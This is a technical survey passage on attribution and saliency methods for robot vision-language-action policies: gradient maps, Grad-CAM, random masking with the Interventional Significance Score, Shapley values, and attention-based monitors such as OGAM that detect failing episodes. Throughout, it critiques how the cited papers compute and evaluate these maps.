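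*See like a Robot* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the linear case. It gives π0.5 a second input, a grid containing the 3D position, relative to the gripper, of the surface point seen at each pixel. It then computes the gradient of the gripper's predicted motion over the next 25 steps with respect to these coordinates and, separately, to the colours. The coordinate gradients were concentrated on the target object, while the colour gradients were more spread out. The absolute sizes of the two gradients aren't comparable, because one is in motion per unit of distance and the other in motion per unit of brightness. The results of a masking test were consistent with the coordinate map. Hiding the coordinates of the robot and target lowered success from 52.9% to 42.1%, while hiding those of as many pixels elsewhere left it above 51%.

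A gradient covers only tiny changes. If the network's response to a cue has levelled off, the gradient can be near zero even though removing the cue would change the action. Integrated gradients address this by averaging over a series of images between a corrupted version x̃ and the real one x:

score_p = (x_p − x̃_p) × average of ∂s/∂x_p along the path from x̃ to x

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the token embeddings of models that guide robots through buildings. The resulting maps were diffuse, perhaps because the gradient weakens over the long path back through the model.

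### Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside the network, usually the last convolutional one. That layer's output consists of channels, each a small grid A^k that responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, the average of its gradients over the grid's Z cells. It then adds the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero, a step called rectification:

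α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s/∂A^k_ij

G_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

In the following invented example, s is the gripper's movement to the right. Channel 1 responds to a cup in the top left cell and channel 2 to a bowl in the bottom right.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Gradient for channel 1 | Gradient for channel 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (cup) | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
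| Top right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right (bowl) | 0 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

The gradients average to α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = −0.2, so the cup's cell gets 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the bowl's cell gets −0.2 × 3 = −0.6. Rectification sets the negative value to zero, which removes the bowl from the map even though it affects the movement.

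Rectification makes sense in image classification, where a negative value is evidence for some other class, but in a robot's action the sign only indicates direction. If the analyst defines s as movement to the left, every gradient changes sign, and the map shows 0.6 at the bowl and nothing at the cup for the same policy and image. Plotting the absolute value of the weighted sum, or drawing one map for each sign, avoids this problem.

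Gradient-weighted attention applies a similar idea to attention weights. A common version multiplies each weight by its gradient, rectifies the product and averages over heads:

average over h of max(0, a_ij × ∂s/∂a_ij)

This removes attention that has no effect on s and, unlike raw attention, can produce different maps for the gripper and the elbow. *LaST-R1* (2026) takes a similar approach, applying Grad-CAM to the attention from action tokens to image tokens. It reports scattered maps for a policy that outputs actions directly and concentrated maps for one that first generates reasoning tokens. The rectified version has the same problem with signs as Grad-CAM.

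### Which number to differentiate

A policy that predicts seven values for each of 50 steps outputs 350 numbers, and any of them could be s. Suppose the cup-and-bowl policy that relies equally on both objects decides when to close its gripper using only the distance between its fingers and the cup. A gradient map for the reach would include the bowl, but a map for the gripper command would show only the cup, so someone who computed only the gripper map would miss the shortcut.

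Combining the outputs into one number creates other problems. In a plain sum, movements in opposite directions can cancel. The norm of the chunk, √(Σ a_i²), weights each output's gradient by the output's size, so if the outputs are absolute joint angles, a joint held still at a large angle can dominate the map. Lee and colleagues don't specify how they reduce 25 steps of motion to one number. Separate maps for position, rotation and gripper are easier to interpret.

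*DynaFLIP* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to the negative squared error between the predicted action a and the demonstrated action a*, and describes the resulting map as showing which regions most support accurate prediction. But the gradient of (a − a*)² contains the factor a − a*, which is zero when the prediction is exact. A policy that fits a demonstration perfectly therefore produces a blank map, whether or not it uses a shortcut, and an imperfect policy produces a map dominated by the outputs with the largest errors. Computing the error also requires a demonstrated action, so this method can't be used on new scenes in a rollout. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) differentiates the training loss of flow policies, which also requires a demonstrated action. Makowski and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the average log-probability of the action tokens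 the model generated, but this works only for policies that output actions as tokens.

### Denoising steps, cameras and joint positions

The repeated steps of diffusion and flow policies complicate both kinds of map. In a flow policy, each step adds a small correction that depends on the observation o, starting from the noise A₀:

A_(n+1) = A_n + δ · v(A_n, o)

The noise doesn't depend on the image, so the image affects the action only through the corrections v. To explain the final action, an analyst has to backpropagate through all the corrections. Differentiating a single correction takes less compute but explains only one change to an intermediate action. The number of steps varies widely between policies. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares three policies, which take 100, 10 and 1 steps.

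Different noise can also lead to a different action and therefore a different map. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* uses the same initial noise for all the policies it compares and reads their attention at the last of ten steps.

Most robots have more than one camera, and scaling each camera's map separately hides which one matters. *World-to-Wrist* rescales every map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A camera that receives 2% of the attention then looks as vivid as one that receives 60%. A bright tabletop in the first camera's map could suggest that the policy relies on the background, even if that reliance hardly affects the robot. The scaling also exaggerates small differences. If one image of 256 patches received all the attention, an even share would be 0.0039 per patch, but weights between 0.0038 and 0.0040 would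 still fill the whole colour range. Dividing each weight by the even share instead, as *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* does, preserves the size of the differences. Leaving a camera out hides even more. *FEWT* (2025) shows Grad-CAM only for the top camera of a two-armed robot, and *Gaze Prompts* maps only the head camera.

Joint positions don't appear on an image map. A policy could largely replay a memorised trajectory from its joint positions, and its image map would still have a bright spot because the map is scaled to its own maximum. Analysts can also compute gradients for the joint positions, but these are in units of action per radian, so they can't be compared directly with pixel gradients. Multiplying each gradient by how much its input typically varies in the training data puts pixels and joints on a roughly common scale.

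### How the pooling layer affects the map

Chen, Hu and colleagues used saliency maps, another name for attribution maps, to compare ways of condensing an image before it reaches the action network. They trained policies with the same image encoder, a ResNet-18 convolutional network, and four kinds of pooling. For an 84 × 84 image, the encoder produces 512 channels on a grid of only 3 × 3 cells. Average and maximum pooling reduce each channel to one number, and a third version passes on all the values. Spatial softmax turns each channel F into probabilities and passes on the average position, here for the horizontal coordinate:

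p_ij = exp(F_ij/τ) / Σ_mn exp(F_mn/τ)

x = Σ_ij p_ij x_ij

The constant τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the strongest cell.

| Pooling | Numbers passed on | Success on three short tasks | Success on ToolHang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial softmax | 64 | 90.0% | 4.7% |
| Average | 512 | 81.1% | 7.3% |
| Maximum | 512 | 71.9% | 8.0% |
| None | 4,608 | 70.7% | 8.7% |

The short tasks come from the simulated benchmark robomimic, and their figures are averages over three types of policy, with three training runs each. On these tasks, spatial softmax had both the highest success and the most localised maps, centred on the objects. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that the two are connected. On ToolHang, which requires precise insertion and hanging of a tool, spatial softmax had the lowest success of the four. The gap is small, since 4.7% and 8.7% would be 7 and 13 successes in 150 rollouts.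 The researchers attribute the low success to the coarse grid, and applying spatial softmax at several resolutions raised it to 11.3%. A localised map on an easy task evidently doesn't guarantee that the policy has the spatial detail a harder task needs.

The paper doesn't state how the maps were computed. With gradient methods, the pooling layer would affect the result. Average pooling gives every cell of a channel the same gradient, while maximum pooling gives a gradient only to the strongest cell. With spatial softmax, adding the same amount to all nine cells of a channel leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the nine gradients must sum to zero. Each Grad-CAM weight α_k is the average of those gradients, so it is also zero, and Grad-CAM on that layer gives a blank map whatever the policy relies on. Two policies with different pooling layers could therefore have different maps even if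 their encoders had learned identical features.

### What each map costs

In the table below, a forward pass means generating one action chunk. For a diffusion or flow policy, that includes every denoising step, but the image encoder needs to run only once.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map or rollout | 1 | 0 |
| Input gradient, Grad-CAM or gradient-weighted attention | 1 | 1 for each choice of s |
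| Integrated gradients with N images | N | N |
| Input gradients for all 350 outputs separately | 1 | 350 |

Attention maps take almost no extra computation because the robot runs the forward pass anyway. However, fast implementations of attention discard the weights, so the analyst has to switch to a slower one. Gradient maps need a backward pass, which takes more memory, especially through 100 denoising steps, because the computer must store the intermediate results of each step. Masking maps need no backward pass, but they take a separate forward pass for each region the analyst hides.

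## How does masking parts of the image measure what a policy uses?

A masking test hides part of the camera image and measures how much the policy's action changes. Unlike a gradient, it can show the effect of removing a whole bowl from view. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods work by removing inputs and differ in three choices: what replaces the hidden part, which behaviour to measure, and how to combine the measurements into a score. Each choice can determine whether a shortcut appears on the map.

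### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest version is occlusion, which Covert and colleagues credit to Zeiler and Fergus (2014). The analyst covers one region, runs the network, uncovers the region and moves on to the next. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, apply a form of it to π0.5. They blur a block of 2 × 2 patches and compute

r(S) = loss with region S hidden − loss with the full image

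The loss is the policy's error relative to the demonstrated action. The method also masks each camera's entire image and weights that camera's map by the effect, so a camera that hardly influences the action can't look as important as one that does.

The change in loss when a region is masked shows whether that region was helping or hurting the policy's prediction. Suppose a policy follows a bowl that always stands beside the cup in the training scenes. Hiding the bowl in those scenes makes the prediction worse, so the bowl gets a positive score. If someone moves the bowl so that it misleads the policy, hiding it can improve the prediction, which makes the score negative. A score based on how far the action moves would be positive in both cases, and it would not require a demonstrated action.

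Occlusion can miss a region the policy uses if another region supplies the same information. For example, many robots have both a fixed camera and a wrist camera. If the policy can locate a cup from either view, hiding the cup in one view changes nothing, so both views score zero.

### Random masks

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a method for image classifiers, hides many regions at once. To make each mask, it randomly fills a 7 × 7 grid with zeros and ones, enlarges the grid to the size of the image while smoothing the edges between cells, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Multiplying the image by the mask turns the hidden areas black. A pixel's score is the average probability the classifier gives to the class of interest over all masks that leave that pixel visible.

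The masks use a coarse grid because masking pixels independently can change the output greatly for no meaningful reason, and because there are far too many possible pixel masks to sample well. Even with the grid, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some of their maps were still noisy.

They also introduced two tests of a map that don't depend on what a person considers relevant. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the class probability falls. Insertion starts from a blurred image, restores the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the probability rises. On one of the two networks, maps made by random masking did better on both tests than maps made with a sliding square. They scored 0.108 against 0.142 for deletion, where lower is better, and 0.727 against 0.662 for insertion, where higher is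 better.

### The Interventional Significance Score

*Embodied Interpretability* adapts this method to robot policies. An action has no class probability that could fall, so the Interventional Significance Score (ISS) measures how far the action moves from the one the policy predicts with the full images. For one moment in a rollout, the procedure is:

1. Compute the action a* from the unmasked images.
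2. Draw N random masks on a 7 × 7 grid and enlarge them to the size of the image.
3. For each mask k, replace the hidden areas with a blurred copy of the same image and compute the new action a_k.
4. Compute the squared difference δ_k = ‖a_k − a*‖².
5. Add δ_k to the score of every patch that mask k hides, then divide each total by Nh, where h is the probability that a mask hides a given patch.

In a formula,

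score_i = (1 / Nh) × sum of δ_k over all masks k that hide patch i

On average, this equals the mean action change among the masks that hide patch i. Petsiuk and colleagues instead average over the masks that leave a pixel visible. The procedure can save time by skipping some time steps and interpolating between the maps on either side. Makowski and colleagues extend ISS to the instruction by deleting words or replacing them with their opposites.

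It is unclear how much of the image the masks hide. The experiments use N = 100 and p = 0.3. The algorithm and appendix describe p as the probability of keeping a patch, but the tests of different settings describe it as the probability of masking one. The formulas fit the first description, so h would be 0.7 and the masks would hide most of the image. The tests don't settle which description is right, because the action error neither rises nor falls steadily with p. The value 0.3 was chosen because it disturbed the action least, which doesn't show that it gives the most accurate map.

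### Why irrelevant patches do not score zero

Suppose that h = 0.3 and that hiding one important patch changes the action by 1, while hiding any other patch has no effect. Every mask that hides the important patch gives δ = 1, so its score is 1. Of the masks that hide a given irrelevant patch, 30% also hide the important one and give δ = 1. The rest give δ = 0, so every irrelevant patch scores 0.3.

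The map thus has a floor at h, which is 0.7 if the masks hide 70% of the image. Subtracting the average of δ over all masks would reduce the scores of irrelevant patches to zero. *Embodied Interpretability* omits this step because it doesn't change the ranking of the patches, but the subtraction does change totals. Without it, in an image of 256 patches with h = 0.3 and only one relevant patch, the 255 irrelevant ones would hold almost 99% of the total score.

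### Redundant patches and Shapley values

Now suppose either of two patches is enough for the policy to choose the right action. The action changes by 1 only if a mask hides both. Of the masks that hide one of them, a fraction h also hide the other, so each of the two patches scores h. An irrelevant patch scores h², because a fraction h² of the masks that hide it also hide both important patches.

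| Method | Each of the two important patches | Each irrelevant patch |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one patch at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Random masks, h = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Random masks, h = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 |

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to an image, the method starts with every patch hidden and reveals the patches in random order. Each patch receives credit for the improvement that occurs when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

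φ_i = average over orders of [v(earlier patches and i) − v(earlier patches)]

Here v is 1 if the visible patches are enough for the right action and 0 otherwise. Whichever of the two important patches appears first restores the action and gets a credit of 1, and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 0.5. Irrelevant patches have a value of 0, and the values always add up to the difference in v between showing every patch and showing none. An exact calculation requires every subset of patches, about 560 trillion for a 7 × 7 grid, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of orders.

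Masking one region at a time can miss a shortcut when the image contains redundant cues. If a policy can recognise its task from either the tablecloth or the wall, masking only one of them would not change its actions. Both would score zero, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the policy uses neither.

*Embodied Interpretability* uses one name for two different scores. Its formal definition replaces a single token and leaves the others intact, which would give both redundant patches a score of zero. Its algorithm uses random masks and would give both a score of h. The paper proves that the algorithm has no systematic error in estimating the average over random masks, but the proof doesn't cover the formal definition.

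### Squared error as a substitute for KL divergence

The definition of ISS compares distributions of actions, while the algorithm compares single actions. To compare distributions, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = average of log(P(a)/Q(a)) over actions a drawn from P

This is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to the actions that P produces. If the policy's actions follow a Gaussian distribution with the same fixed variance σ² in every direction, and masking moves only its mean from μ to μ̃, the divergence simplifies to

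KL = ‖μ − μ̃‖² / 2σ²

Since σ is fixed, the squared difference between the means is proportional to the KL divergence, so both rank the patches in the same order. The paper limits this argument to tasks in which the policy follows one dominant course of action.

The argument fails when several actions are equally good. For example, a policy might pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right with equal probability. Masking an irrelevant patch leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero. But two independently sampled actions lie on opposite sides half of the time, so their average squared difference is 200 cm². Comparing average actions instead can hide a real change. If a mask makes the policy drive straight into the obstacle, the average position is still zero, so the squared difference between the averages is also zero.

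This affects the paper's experiments in principle, because π0.5 is a flow policy. Using the same noise for every mask prevents the false change, but the map then applies only to the action that this noise produces.

### Fidelity and cost

*Embodied Interpretability* tested whether ISS is faithful by distorting irrelevant regions in 1,000 simulated episodes: changing their texture, warping them or blurring parts of them. It then measured how closely changes in the map followed changes in π0.5's action. For the three kinds of distortion, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention in the vision encoder. They were lowest, at 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40, for a third method that scores each patch by the length of its feature vector.

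The test is partly circular because ISS measures action change, and maps score well on the test when they follow action change. The overlap is greatest for the blurred patches, since ISS uses the same kind of mask and fill. The overlap is incomplete because ISS compares the masked actions for a distorted image with the unmasked action for that same image, so a distortion that shifts all of these actions by the same amount would leave the map unchanged.

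A more serious problem is that the test doesn't check whether the highlights are in the right place. It measures the change between two maps by their cosine similarity, which compares them patch by patch. Shuffling the patches of every map in the same way would put the highlights in the wrong places without changing any of the similarities or correlations.

The floor also makes cosine similarity hard to interpret, because two maps can have a high similarity even when their highlights are in different places. If one cell in a 7 × 7 map scores 1 and the others score 0.7, moving the peak to any other cell gives a map with a similarity of 0.996 to the original. When the researchers added noise to irrelevant regions, the ISS maps before and after had a similarity of 0.995, compared with 0.959 for attention. The high ISS value is weak evidence that the highlight stayed in the same place.

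ISS took 5.18 seconds per time step with 100 masks, about 66 times as long as one ordinary inference (0.079 seconds). This is too slow to run while the robot is moving but practical for recorded episodes. Hiding each of the 768 patches from three cameras separately would require 768 forward passes. Using 100 masks requires fewer passes, but the scores are noisier than they would be with the thousands of masks Petsiuk and colleagues used. In the one-patch example with h = 0.3, if 36 masks happen to hide the important patch instead of the expected 30, its score is 1.2 instead of 1. Dividing by the actual number of masks that hid the patch would give exactly 1.

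### What to put in the hidden region

A network needs a value for every pixel, so a masked region has to be filled with something else. Black squares don't occur in demonstrations, and a policy might respond to one as if it were an object or a hole in the table. The action could then change even if the policy never used what the square covers. Petsiuk and colleagues give a similar example from classification, in which an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background can look like a balloon.

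Blur creates fewer artificial edges, but it preserves colours and large shapes, so Covert and colleagues don't consider it full removal. This is a particular problem when measuring reliance on the background. Some policies in *When Listening Becomes Easier* chose their task by whether the background was brown or white. A blurred brown background is still brown, so ISS could give it a low score even though it determines the robot's behaviour. A weak blur removes even less. *Embodied Interpretability* gives the blur's standard deviation as 0.25 without a clear unit, and if the unit is pixels, the blur would hardly alter the image.

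The formal definition of ISS instead replaces masked tokens with the average token from the training data, to keep the input within the range the network was trained on. But an average of many patches may not resemble any real patch. The vision encoder has also mixed information between tokens by this point, so replacing one doesn't remove all the information from that spot in the image. Replacing a token may also remove too much if it stores information about the whole scene, as Cui and colleagues found for some background patches.

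Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the masked area with something plausible, such as more table where the bowl was. Covert and colleagues favour a related ideal, averaging the model's output over everything that could fill the hidden part, with each possibility weighted by its probability given the visible part. They argue that only this approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

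Even an ideal fill, one that follows the demonstrations, can fail to reveal a shortcut. If the bowl always stands 20 cm to the left of the cup in the demonstrations, the fill would use the visible cup to put the hidden bowl back in the same place. Hiding the bowl would then have no effect, even on a policy that follows only the bowl. Choosing the bowl's position without regard to the cup would reveal the shortcut, but it would also show the policy arrangements that were not in its training data. Any test for this shortcut has to include some unfamiliar arrangements.

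Comparing several fills at least shows whether a result depends on a particular one. Shi and colleagues use background replacement, black and a mosaic. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) replaced whole camera views with an average image, grey, blur or noise, and the resulting importance rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.82. The rankings agree reasonably well, but all four fills look unnatural and could disturb the policy in similar ways. Zhu and colleagues try to reduce the effect of this disturbance by scoring each block relative to others from the same camera. These relative scores always add up to one, so a block can score highly even when none of the blocks matters. Another control is to cover an equally large area that the policy is unlikely to need and measure how much the action changes.

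### Scoring by task success

A change in the action doesn't always change the outcome. A robot can drift by two centimetres while reaching for a cup and correct this later, but an error of a few millimetres can ruin an insertion. Kim and Park therefore score inputs by whether the robot completes the task.

They tested OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks. For each task, they took one successful rollout and divided it into three to six phases at points where the actions changed sharply. Each phase has four blocks of input: the fixed camera, the wrist camera, the joint state and the instruction. They then reran the task from the same starting position with some blocks replaced, and the robot's altered movements determined the images that followed. They restored the blocks one by one in 128 random orders to estimate each block's Shapley value, which measures its contribution to success.

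The rankings were checked with versions of deletion and insertion based on task success. Deletion replaces the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measures how much success the robot loses. Insertion keeps only those blocks and measures how much success returns. A higher score is better for both, unlike in the classifier version of deletion, where a lower score is better.

| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
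|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Hiding one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking blocks by the immediate change in the action, the method closest to ISS, worked much better than chance but clearly worse than ranking them by task success. This comparison is partly circular, like the ISS test, because IMPACT-VLA optimises for the outcome that the test measures and uses the same fill as the test. IMPACT-VLA's advantage over hiding one block at a time was clear only for insertion. Insertion scores are low for every method because a robot that sees only five of about 20 blocks nearly always fails.

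The experiments also provide evidence of redundancy. In 1,046 pairs of blocks from different phases, restoring the later block raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points when the earlier one was intact and by 8.2 points when it was missing. Kim and Park chose these pairs because they showed this pattern, so the selection explains part of the difference. However, when they retested 38 of the pairs under new conditions, the average difference was still 6.6 points.

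IMPACT-VLA can show that a robot needs its wrist camera while grasping, but not whether it uses the cup or the bowl in that camera's view. A task with five phases has 20 blocks and takes 2,688 rollouts. Dividing each camera view into 7 × 7 cells would give 490 image blocks for the same task, and 128 random orders would take almost 63,000 rollouts.

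## How is a map turned into a score, and does the score predict failure?

A viewer has to judge by eye how much of a heatmap falls in the wrong place, so comparing policies or hundreds of episodes requires a numerical score. Researchers usually compute one by overlaying the map on a mask that labels each part of the image as robot, target object or background, then measuring how much of the map falls on each. A simulator can supply exact masks, but on a real robot a segmentation network has to generate them.

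### Mass, overlap and peak

Let a_j be the map's value at patch j, and let M be the set of patches the task needs, such as those showing the robot and the target. Shi and colleagues use three scores:

Mass(M) = sum of a_j over the patches in M / sum of a_j over all patches

IoU₉₀(M) = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

Hit(M) = 1 if the patch with the highest value is in M, and 0 otherwise

H is the 10% of patches with the highest values. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of patches in both H and M divided by the number in at least one. Peak hit depends on a single patch, so researchers average it over many time steps.

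These scores can give conflicting results for the same map. If one background patch receives high attention whatever the image shows, the peak misses the target, but the IoU hardly changes. Extreme values can also distort mass. *Restricting the Flow* (2020), which evaluates maps for image classifiers, found that plain gradient maps scored best on mass for one network because a few extreme pixels dominated the sum. The paper therefore counts how many of the n highest-scoring pixels lie inside a box around the object, where n is the number of pixels in the box. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses both the mass score and this kind of rank-based score, under the names relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy.

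The maximum IoU₉₀ also depends on the size of the target. In an image of 256 patches, H contains 26. If the target covers only 5 patches, even a perfect map scores only 5/26, or 0.19, whereas a region of 26 patches can score 1. The robot and target together can therefore score higher than the target alone, as they do in Shi and colleagues' results, partly because they cover more of the image.

### Why a score needs an area baseline

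Suppose the robot and target cover 26 of 256 patches and receive 40% of the attention.

| Region | Patches | Share of attention | Average per patch | Relative to an even map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and target | 26 | 40% | 1.54% | 3.9 |
| Background | 230 | 60% | 0.26% | 0.67 |

The background holds 60% of the attention but covers 90% of the image, so each task patch gets about six times as much attention as a background patch. Without the area, the 60% could suggest that the policy relies mainly on its surroundings. A score therefore needs an area baseline, such as the share of attention a completely even map would put on the same region.

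*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) accounts for this baseline in its outside-inside ratio, which divides the average relevance per pixel outside the object's box by the average inside it. The same calculation with patches gives 0.17 in the example. According to the paper, a high ratio indicates heavy use of context, but a box around a slim, slanted object also contains a lot of background. Pixel masks avoid that problem.

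The average per patch shouldn't replace the total, though, because a transformer adds up the contributions of all the patches. A tablecloth's colour is visible in many patches, and if 230 of them all encode brown, their small weights could add up to a large influence on the action. Reporting the total together with the area lets a reader see both concentrated and diffuse cues.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

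*Embodied Interpretability* measures background reliance with the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR), which it computes from its random-masking maps (ISS). It divides the image into the robot, the "support" the task needs, and nuisance regions, which include wall colours, reflections and distractors. The ratio is

NMR@k = average over images of |H_k ∩ nuisance| / |H_k|

where H_k contains the highest-scoring patches that together hold k% of the map's total. The ratio counts patches, despite the word "mass" in its name. However, the paper's appendices describe it in two other ways: as a count of the highest-scoring pixels, and as the nuisance region's share of the whole map's value. In the example above, if half of the top 26 patches lay in the background and all of the background were nuisance, the count would give 50% and the share of value 60%.

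None of these versions has an area baseline, which is a bigger problem because ISS maps have a floor above zero. With one relevant patch among 256 and a floor of 0.3, the top 10% of the total score is spread over 24 patches. Of these, 23 are irrelevant, and sampling noise determines which ones are included. If 60% of the irrelevant patches are nuisance, the expected NMR is about 58%, even though the policy ignores every nuisance patch. Real maps usually have more than one influential patch, which weakens the effect.

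Nuisance area may also explain why scores differ between cameras. When the researchers altered the images of a jar-closing task in four ways, NMR@10 was 0.02–0.15 in the wrist camera's view, 0.24–0.56 in the front view and 0.21–0.38 in the overhead view. The wrist camera films the gripper and jar from close up, so its image probably contains less nuisance area.

Relying on the table's texture, one of the best-documented problems, would not raise a policy's NMR, because the definition of support includes table surfaces. In Xie and colleagues' tests, patterned paper on the tabletop reduced success far more than the same paper on the wall, but only the wall would count as nuisance.

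### The correlation with success

*Embodied Interpretability* fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on these and 23 unseen ones, with 25 trials for each of five random seeds on each of the 41 tasks. The correlation between NMR@10 and success was −0.77, so tasks with more nuisance in their maps tended to have lower success. A linear fit would account for 59% of the variance in success.

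The 205 data points are closer to 41 independent points, because 13 of the 18 seen tasks had exactly the same success rate with all five seeds. With 41 points, a correlation of −0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.87 to −0.61. The 10% cutoff was also the best of five that the researchers tried, which favours a stronger correlation. This probably matters little, because they report only slightly weaker correlations at the lowest and highest cutoffs, 1% and 20%.

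Pooling seen and unseen tasks is a more serious issue. Average success was 59% on seen tasks and 24% on unseen ones, so any quantity that differs between the two groups will correlate with success. Based on the success rates listed for each task, whether a task was seen accounts for about 24% of the variance between tasks. A score that only separated the two groups could therefore reach a correlation no stronger than about −0.49, so pooling may inflate the result but can't produce all of it.

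Task difficulty might explain much of the rest. The policy never succeeded at putting a ring on a peg, placing cups on a holder or sorting shapes, although it had trained on all three. It always succeeded at pushing buttons and sliding a block. Tasks that need precision often involve small objects, which are harder to handle and leave more of the image as background. NMR could therefore be high and success low on the same tasks even if the background influenced none of the policy's actions.

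A better test would hold the task fixed and compare several policies, or compare successful and failed episodes of one policy. The five seeds can't provide this comparison because success on most seen tasks hardly varied between them. The experiment also covers only one fine-tuned policy, so it shows that NMR can help rank tasks by how well that policy performs, but not that NMR can identify which of two policies relies on a shortcut.

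### Attention in successful and failed episodes

*DTP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared individual episodes instead of task averages. It ran three VLAs (SpatialVLA, Nora and UniVLA) on SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark, and added up the attention from action tokens to "unimportant" parts of the image. For all three models, this total was higher in failed episodes than in successful ones (p < 0.001), especially in the middle of the episode, when the robot began to grasp and move the object. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't show how many failures a threshold on this attention would catch. Task difficulty could also explain part of the difference, if harder tasks contributed more of the failed episodes.

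Li and colleagues used the model itself, rather than object masks, to select the patches most relevant to the instruction, and counted all the others as the unimportant region. Their pruning experiments suggest that this label was often wrong. Removing random image tokens from the unimportant region lowered SpatialVLA's average success on four tasks from 29.2% to 17.7%, and UniVLA's from 68.7% to 62.5%. The policies evidently needed some of that information, so attention to it was not necessarily a mistake.

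*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) measured how well attention separates success from failure in 80 episodes of long tasks, 44 successful and 36 failed. It used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Score | Early part of the episode | Whole episode |
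|---|---|---|
| Attention mass on the target | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Attention density on the target | 0.89 | 0.70 |

Density adjusts for the target's area, so the small drop from 0.93 to 0.89 suggests that area explains little of the early result. The early part ends when the robot picks up the first object or after a third of the episode, whichever comes first. This cutoff makes it less likely that the attention changed only because the robot had already dropped or knocked over an object. Attention density on the destination, which was not yet relevant, gave an AUC of only 0.55, so the signal was specific to the object the robot needed next.

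These figures come from a single attention head and a small set of episodes, and differences in task difficulty could still contribute to them. They also don't show that the attended patches drove the action, and the results in *Beyond Attention Magnitude* (2026) are a reason not to assume so. On a drawer task, a policy that kept only low-attention image tokens succeeded 77.3% of the time, 4.6 percentage points more than with all its tokens and significantly more than with only high-attention ones. High-attention tokens worked better on a task that involved moving one object near another.

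### Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, developed a monitor that uses attention to detect a failing episode early enough to stop the robot. Their method, Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring (OGAM), compares how attention moves during an episode with how it moved during a successful one. It starts from a gradient-weighted attention map whose values a_p sum to 1. The attention share of object o is

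s_o = Σ_p a_p c_(p,o)

where c_(p,o) is the fraction of patch p that the object's mask covers. A patch half covered by a bowl thus contributes half its attention to the bowl.

The shares then go into four channels: the objects named in the instruction, the other object that gets the most attention, all remaining objects, and the gripper. For "put the bowl on the plate", the bowl and plate go in the same channel. Grouping objects by role makes different tasks comparable. The monitor takes the square root of each channel so that large shares don't dominate the comparison.

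Two successful runs may spend different amounts of time reaching or grasping, so comparing them second by second would produce false alarms. Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one moment in an episode match several moments in the other, while keeping their order. If c(i, j) is the difference between the channels at moment i of the new episode and moment j of the reference, the lowest total cost of aligning them up to that point is

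D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

The monitor computes two scores from these costs. The on-track score is the cost of matching the episode so far to the best-fitting opening part of the reference, and it rises when attention moves to the wrong object. The completion score is the cost of matching some opening part of the episode to the entire reference. It stays high if the robot freezes while attending to the right object, a failure that the on-track score would miss. The monitor divides both costs by the combined length of the matched parts.

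The monitor subtracts from each score its average over successful episodes of the same task at the same moment. It ignores the first two seconds, while attention settles, and then stops the robot if either result stays above a threshold for three seconds, so the earliest possible stop is at five seconds.

Darwish and colleagues set the threshold using only successful episodes. For each one, they calculated the lowest threshold that would let it continue, leaving that episode out of the averages. They then chose a threshold that would let about 95% of the successes continue. For π0.5, which had 119 successes, this was the 114th smallest value. The false-stop rate is therefore near 5% largely by design, and the researchers don't claim that it will hold for new episodes.

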